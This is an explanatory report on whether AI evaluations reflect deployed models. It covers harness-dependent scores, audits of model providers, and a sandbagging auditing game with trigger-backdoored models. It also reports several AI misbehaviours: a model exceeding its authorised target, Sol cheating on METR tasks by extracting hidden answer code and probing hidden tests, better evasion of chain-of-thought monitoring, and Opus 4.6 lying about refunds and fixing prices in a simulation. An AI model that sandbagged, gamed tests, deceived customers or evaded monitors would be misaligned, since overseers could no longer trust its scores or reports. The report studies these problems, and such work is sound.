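A model may also be tested without the filters and other safeguards in the finished product. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on one test. Sol was tested without production safeguards, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the finished product would do this. Finally, customers may use a different setup from the one tested. They can often choose the *reasoning effort* (how much the model reasons before it answers), and they run the model inside software that controls its inputs and memory.

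### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It needs a *harness* to play, which is software that shows it each frame, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

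| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. When both harnesses are run at high effort, the gap is 45 points. Astra did far better in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

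OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation in July. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, use them. The company benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is specific and fits ARC Prize's results for Astra.

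ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Adapter measures a model together with the software its developer built for it. The Adapter result is probably closer to what a Codex user gets. A company that builds its own product on Astra might get something closer to the Standard result, depending on how it handles the model's memory. ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the Adapter preserves, so it sees less of what the model is doing in the more realistic test.

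Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, but Astra's 99.9% did not. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

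### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which had different weights from the version it released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its rules. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the ranking, it ranked around 32nd.

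Meta's announcement called the high-scoring version experimental, so a careful reader could have noticed that it wasn't the model that anyone could download. The votes were a fair measure of the experimental version, but they didn't apply to the downloadable one.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Someone who has a trusted copy of a model can test whether a service is running it, but the obvious approaches don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models to identify themselves and got the family name at best. Direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make one company's model identify itself as another's. They also compared the outputs of services and local copies for two models, with each set to choose the most probable token at every step, which in theory should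 give identical text. Across 100 prompts the outputs never matched exactly, probably because providers' hardware and software do the arithmetic slightly differently.

The comparison therefore has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set it up as a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. They took 25 snippets from Wikipedia, asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per snippet from each source. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the sources is then

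D = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and two of the service's answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 10. Then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero.

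The distance D won't be exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large a distance chance alone produces. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute D, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ. An honest service then has at most about a 5% chance of failing the test.

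In trials with known changes, including quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text), the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It could often detect fine-tuning even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text, because training on one subject shifts a model's answers on others.

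Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, and they used a stricter 1% threshold. Eleven of the 31 failed, though fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one of them was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that the answers differ but not why, and the cause could be a bug or a cost-saving measure. A pass is also inconclusive. Together AI passed every test even though it had said publicly that it used quantization. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

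Cai and colleagues studied the case where a provider tries to hide the change. They trained classifiers to tell the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks didn't help much either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a harder science test, the 8-bit version scored higher.

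In these experiments, the test of Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. It did better on a larger model, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the uncompressed model. This is because the expected distance shrinks to λ² of its full value when a fraction λ of the answers come from a substitute, so substituting one answer in five leaves one twenty-fifth of the distance.

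Log-probabilities are much more sensitive, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software method. But they require a reference copy, and the provider can stop supplying them.

Two later papers apply such tests to companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines the two-sample test with a method that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On two benchmarks, one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a reseller's traffic goes to a substitute model.

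### Silent updates

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, but an evaluator can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones to test whether anything has changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages each token's value over several requests, measures how far the averages have moved, and compares that shift with those produced by random reshuffling, as before. On small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

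Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real. To limit false alarms, they counted only very large jumps, so they probably missed smaller changes. They wrote to four providers about earlier cases. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Most of the tracked services run models with public weights, and such models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. They found no changes in 19 OpenAI services.

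Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log-probabilities at all. The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It relies on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If two tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first over the second at temperature T are

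exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

Suppose two tokens have exactly tied scores and an update moves them apart by 0.001. At a temperature of 1, the odds of the higher-scoring token over the other go from 1 to about 1.001, and an evaluator would need millions of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, the odds go from 1 to about 22,000, so a prompt that used to produce either token about equally often now produces the same one practically every time.

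The method therefore looks for prompts for which the model's most likely answers are almost equally probable. It sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services and report that it performs as well as the best grey-box methods and costs a thirtieth as much as other black-box methods.

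An outside evaluator could record such a fingerprint while testing a model before release, then compare it with the fingerprint of the version that customers get. A mismatch would give the evaluator something specific to ask the developer about. It wouldn't prove bad faith, because new hardware or a new system prompt can also cause one.

### A provider that recognises the audit

All of these tests assume that the provider treats the evaluator like any other customer. A provider that receives the letter "x" from the same account every hour could easily work out what is going on and send those requests to an unchanged copy. Cai and colleagues describe the same trick for benchmarks, where the provider recognises well-known questions and answers them with the genuine model. (A model might also recognise a test by itself, without the provider's help, which is a separate problem.)

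Most of the theory comes from audits of simpler systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a platform that builds a special interface for its auditor (*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, 2023 preprint, since revised). Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the auditor submits 500 applications from each group. The lender can change 100 of the women's rejections to approvals and appear perfectly fair. If the auditor sees only this interface, no number of queries will reveal the deception, because a fair lender could have given the same answers.

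A platform might also use a fair model during the audit and switch to another afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that this is harder to guard against when the type of model is more flexible, meaning it can fit a wider range of patterns. A flexible model can satisfy the auditor on the tested inputs and still do what the platform wants on others. The experiments used classifiers on tabular data, but large language models are far more flexible, so this manipulation may be even harder to guard against with them.

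*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes an audit that uses a private set of cases with known correct answers. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong, and the auditor can flag it if its error rate is suspiciously high. A public dataset offers no protection, because a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

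An audit that uses a private dataset can still miss manipulation, because honest systems also make mistakes and a platform can hide its changes among them. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 queries, eliminated the hidden unfairness for an easy task, deciding whether a person in a photo was smiling. In the other three settings, some always remained.

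Auditors can learn more by comparing a system's answers with a second source. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that TikTok's official research interface and its public interface gave significantly different results, which they could discover only by comparing the two. The sources don't have to match perfectly. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' two-source experiment, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Even with an honest platform, about 7 in 127 comparisons would therefore disagree. If the platform falsified 10% of the relevant answers, the auditor would expect about 19 disagreements. In their own test, 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. The auditor must get the 94.2% figure from somewhere other than the platform, because the platform could exaggerate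 the normal error rate to hide its changes.

The auditor can also hide which answers it is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The platform has to answer a large public list of questions, and the auditor secretly reads a few of the answers. The platform can no longer manipulate only the answers being checked, but it can still manipulate the whole list, which takes more effort and leaves more manipulated answers to detect. If the list doesn't resemble real use, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the platform treats its customers.

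For language models, the simplest second source of evidence is an ordinary customer account. An evaluator could send the same prompts through its official access and through accounts that the provider can't connect to it, then run a two-sample test on the answers. To pass, a cheating provider would have to recognise the prompts or give ordinary customers the same version it gives the evaluator. This method doesn't work before release, when there are no customers, or for a helpful-only model that the company never sells.

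### Downloaded weights, secure hardware and proofs

When an evaluator downloads a model's weights and runs them independently, the provider can't interfere with the test. The evaluator can compute a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and publish it with the results. Anyone can then check that they have the same weights and repeat the test years later. The hash identifies the weights that were tested, but customers who use the model through a hosted service may get something else, as they apparently did with 11 of the 31 Llama services. The weights also don't include the system prompt or filters that a company adds in its own app.

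Hardware can extend this kind of check to a service somebody else runs. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. In *hardware attestation*, the chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer controls. A customer can compare the signed hash with a published one. This works for closed models too, because the hash doesn't reveal the weights.

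Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure version slowed a Llama model with eight billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, it produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. These slowdowns are tolerable, though the results might differ for the largest models, which run across many chips. Customers would have to trust the chip manufacturer, and the provider would have to publish enough about its software for outsiders to know what the hash represents. Customers would also have to check the signature on their own connections, because a provider could run the approved model on one machine and send most of its traffic to another.

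*Zero-knowledge proofs* remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider attaches a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, without revealing the weights. These proofs are still far too slow for ordinary use. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite a later one, zkLLM, that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. They also mention TOPLOC, a method based on a special kind of hash that needs much less computation.

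All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. A willing developer could publish the hash of the version that outside evaluators tested, and customers could check that they were getting the same one. Any update, however small, would change the hash, so a mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the evaluators' results still applied.

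## Does a test score show all that a system can do?

Even if an evaluator tests the same version that customers use, a poor score may be due to the test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 98.6% came from the same model at the same reasoning effort, so the model was already capable of the higher score when it got the lower one.

A score is a lower bound on ability. If a model solves 40 problems out of 100 without cheating, it can solve those 40, and it might solve more with a better prompt or more time. The difference between the measured score and the best score the model could get is called the *elicitation gap*. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best possible score. If a better prompt raises the score from 40 to 55, the original gap was at least 15 points, and it could have been much larger.

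### Why scores come out too low

The simplest reason a score understates what a model can do is a poor setup. A model that needs to run code will fail if it has no way to run it. The effect of a prompt is also hard to predict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Some apparently random prompts raised the scores of ordinary models, and different models responded to different prompts, so an evaluator can't reuse one good prompt for every model.

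Refusals also lower scores. Testing a helpful-only model solves this problem if the refusals are explicit, but Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model out of explicit refusals might leave it answering worse than it could. If a helpful-only model gives vague answers about pathogens, it might not know the subject, or it might have learned to be vague.

The evaluator may also give the model too few attempts. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who averages over single attempts will report 20%. The higher number matters more when the user can easily tell success from failure, as someone breaking into a network can. Limits on the model's reasoning or number of steps can also lower scores.

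The last cause is *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance by the model. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only teaching the model not to show it. Researchers also worry that a future model might sandbag to avoid restrictions. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that current models can imitate weaker ones and behave differently when they recognise a test.

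The usual remedies each deal with only some of these causes.

| Cause of a low score | Helpful-only model | Chain of thought | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt or tools | No help | May show where the model got stuck | Helps with the method or format, but can't supply a missing tool |
| Refusals | Removes open refusals | May show that the model chose not to answer | Can remove them |
| Too few attempts or steps | No help | May show that the model ran out of room | Little help |
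| Sandbagging | No help | Shows it only if the model writes about it | Worked in one experiment, with a correct example of the same task |

If a model writes in its chain of thought that it will get a question wrong on purpose, the evaluator knows the error was deliberate. If it doesn't write this, the evaluator learns much less, because recent models can do a lot without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete about half of tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Deciding to give a wrong answer probably takes far less work than that. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

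### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether a competent team could catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones.

The red team made two sandbagging models by training them to answer as a much weaker model would, unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The trigger made it possible to check that the models still had the hidden abilities. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when the trigger was present. One model, Cedar, underperformed on nearly everything, while the other, Oak, did so only on a set of hacking challenges.

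The other three models were honest, but the red team chose them to look suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small Llama model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked much bigger.

The blue team saw the models' results on tests of general reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses. It had the weights and could change any part of the prompt, which is more access than most outside evaluators get. It also had a small model it knew to be honest for comparison. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune them on up to sixteen correct examples per test.

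The blue team gave a probability that each model was sandbagging. The team needed to give at least 90% for both sandbagging models and no more than 50% for the honest ones.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
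| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have been right three times. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. Its exact percentages probably don't reflect its real beliefs, since the rules rewarded numbers above 90% or below 50%, and two of its percentages are 49%.

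Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The team was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, after a change of prompt raised its score by eight points. But the team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the general reasoning test, where it was performing at full ability.

### What gave the models away, and what didn't

The blue team read transcripts, by hand and with AI tools, to look for mistakes that seemed deliberate. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's, which makes sense because Cedar had learned to make the mistakes that a real weaker model makes. The honest models, however, looked suspicious. One AI tool noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science test and suggested that Baobab was aiming for a score that was neither suspiciously weak nor suspiciously strong. The team also became suspicious when Yew repeated commands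 that had already failed, although Yew was a padded copy of the model the team was using as its honest reference. The team mistook ordinary weakness for concealment because it expected a large model to be capable.

Prompting worked no better. The team looked for unusually large improvements, on the theory that a sandbagging model has more ability in reserve. Cedar improved less than Yew. Asking the models directly whether they were sandbagging, or trying to jailbreak them into admitting it, didn't work either.

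The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. So black-box methods can detect crude sandbagging, at least when the non-sandbagging models don't behave oddly.

The team also used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. It told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, showed it true and false statements, and trained a probe to tell the resulting activations apart. A high probe score on a test transcript suggested that the model was being deceptive.

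Only Cedar got consistently high scores from the probes across many tests. The blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had trusted the probes. But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options, which the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak to set them off. Maple's scores were too high because the team had calibrated its probe on a small set of conversations. Taylor and colleagues found after the game that a larger set would have fixed this. The probe didn't work at all on Oak, but the team noticed this in its own checks and ignored the result.

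Fine-tuning worked best. The team took one transcript in which Claude solved a problem correctly, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and tested the model again. After training on this single example, Cedar did better than it did with its secret trigger. The team didn't have time to try the method on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

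However, honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on the science test, so the team kept suspecting it. The honest reference model gained ten points on some of the reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, nearly every model rose to almost 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the example. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which would inflate the gains slightly by chance.

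These false alarms matter much less when the evaluator wants to know what a model can do than when they want to know whether it was hiding something. If one example raises an honest model's score by ten points, its original score was too low, and the evaluator should use the higher one. The noughts and crosses result is an exception because the training supplied the answer. Oak is a less extreme case. It gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its trigger, so it may have learned something new as well as revealing what it was hiding.

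The training example also had to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, but this didn't work for a model like Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either. To check for hidden hacking ability, an evaluator therefore needs a correct solution to a hacking problem. This requirement could be a serious obstacle when no person or trusted model can yet do the task. The check also requires fine-tuning access, which Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level doesn't include.

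Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task to remove any sandbagging before they measure dangerous abilities. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. The two games included only ten models and one blue team, so the results don't give a detection rate. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model. The red team had trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that reasoned strategically about sandbagging would leave more evidence in its chain of thought, but it might also resist fine-tuning better than these did. The tests also all had clear right answers, and sandbagging might be harder to notice on a task where people disagree about what a good answer is.

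### When a score is too high

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model did not see the questions during training and did not find a way to pass without doing the task. Passing without doing the task nearly ruined one of the main outside evaluations of 2026.

In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restrictions), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access addressed most of the causes of a low score, though METR's list of what it received doesn't include fine-tuning, the method that worked best in the auditing game.

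METR tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first times people on a set of software tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to the results and finds the point where it crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

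P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A time horizon of 8 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do a day's work. Nor does it mean that the model works for 8 hours, since it may finish much faster than a person.

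Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

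| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The treatment of cheating matters so much because, once a model passes nearly all the hardest tasks in a test, a small difference in its success rate makes a large difference to the estimate. If b is again 1 and we know only how often a model passes 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a time horizon of about 11 hours for a model that passes 40% of them, 144 hours for one that passes 90%, and 304 hours for one that passes 95%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before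 it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so a different verdict on a single task could move the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which wasn't tested. The 11.3 hours could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, although finding the hidden tests takes skill of another kind. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

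METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This seems reasonable, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden jump, which is one of the main things a pre-release evaluation is supposed to catch.

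METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer instruction might have given a more useful measurement. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found large differences in how often models pursued a high score instead of the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If two models with such different rates get the same score on a test that doesn't check for cheating, they probably don't have the same ability.

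### How well can anyone measure capability now?

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a test can't distinguish a very good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. METR had this problem before Sol, even with models that cheated less. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

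The choice of statistical method also matters more as tasks get too easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as the exact length of a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic assumptions. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction by about as much as individual people differ, the time horizons change by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raises them by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore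 better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do, which is what an evaluator needs to know when deciding about that model.

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical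 arguments.

Longer tasks help when models pass everything. Tasks that need judgement help assess work that an automatic marker can't check, but they are harder to use. Somebody has to read the answers, and experts may disagree about them. There may also be no agreed correct example to use for fine-tuning, so it is harder to tell whether a model that designs useless evaluations lacks the ability or needed a better prompt.

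Results from real work suggest that the older tests overstated how capable models are in an office. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's own use of AI agents, estimates that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

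In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length by timing generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. If so, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four. Naam also extrapolated his benchmark figures from another index, since METR hadn't measured the newest models. The gap is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

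### What follows from a low score

Suppose a model solves 15% of the tasks in a hacking test. If it didn't cheat, the evaluator can say that it is able to solve at least that many with these prompts, tools and number of attempts. The evaluator needs more evidence to say that the model can't do much better.

The evaluator needs some reason to think that its setup was about as good as anything a serious attacker would build. Four days of work on prompts and tools is weak evidence of this if the attacker will have six months. The evaluator also needs to know that the model was performing as well as it could. Testing a helpful-only version rules out open refusals. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar tasks is the best available check for sandbagging, and if the score stays near 15% afterwards, hidden ability like that in the auditing game becomes much less likely. Without fine-tuning access,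 the evaluator has to find another reason to believe that the model isn't sandbagging, or assume it.

The tasks also have to resemble the thing the evaluator is worried about. A model that fails at long, self-contained challenges might still be very useful to a human hacker who gets stuck on one step.

How much this matters depends on how far the score is from the level that would cause concern. A model that scores 15% would still be below a danger level of 80% if it gained 35 points, as Oak did from a single example, but the same score is hardly reassuring if the danger starts at 30%. The conclusion also applies only to the methods available at the time. A model that couldn't do something dangerous in June may be able to do it in December because somebody has written better software for it.

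## Does a system behave the same when it recognises a test?

A low score on a test of ability may understate what the model can do. A good result on a test of behaviour can also mislead, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*.

Test awareness affects tests of knowledge less than tests of behaviour. A model that recognises an exam question still can't answer it correctly unless it knows the answer or finds a way to cheat. It might answer badly on purpose, but fine-tuning can partly check for that, and any correct answers still count as evidence of what it knows. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same transcripts as one that always behaves well.

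Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is badly behaved. Here that means it misbehaves in half of the tests that it takes for real use, and in none of the tests that it recognises. If r is the chance that it recognises a test, the chance that it passes is

P(pass | badly behaved) = 1 − (1 − r) × 0.5

An evaluator might initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is badly behaved. In this example, a well-behaved model always passes the test, and a badly behaved one passes whenever it recognises the test and half the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the 20% to 11% if a badly behaved model never recognises the test, but only to 19% if it recognises it nine times in ten. If it always recognises the test, the probability stays at 20%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

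Bad behaviour can be hard to interpret too, because a model may break rules when it thinks the situation is a game. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which the model ran a simulated vending business. Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. It might have treated customers differently if it had believed they were real. The instructions also told it to do "what it takes" to maximise profits.

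### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and had nine frontier models classify them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first systematic measurement.

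Each model's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the highest score on transcripts of models working as agents with tools was 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and twelve models, including several newer ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each closed-model company did best.

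How well a model appears to recognise a test depends heavily on the wording of the question. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues chose up to five for each model from a list of 20, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of real work.

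The choice of real conversations also affects the result. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those by GPT or Gemini models. A model will therefore look better at spotting tests if Claude wrote most of the real conversations in the comparison.

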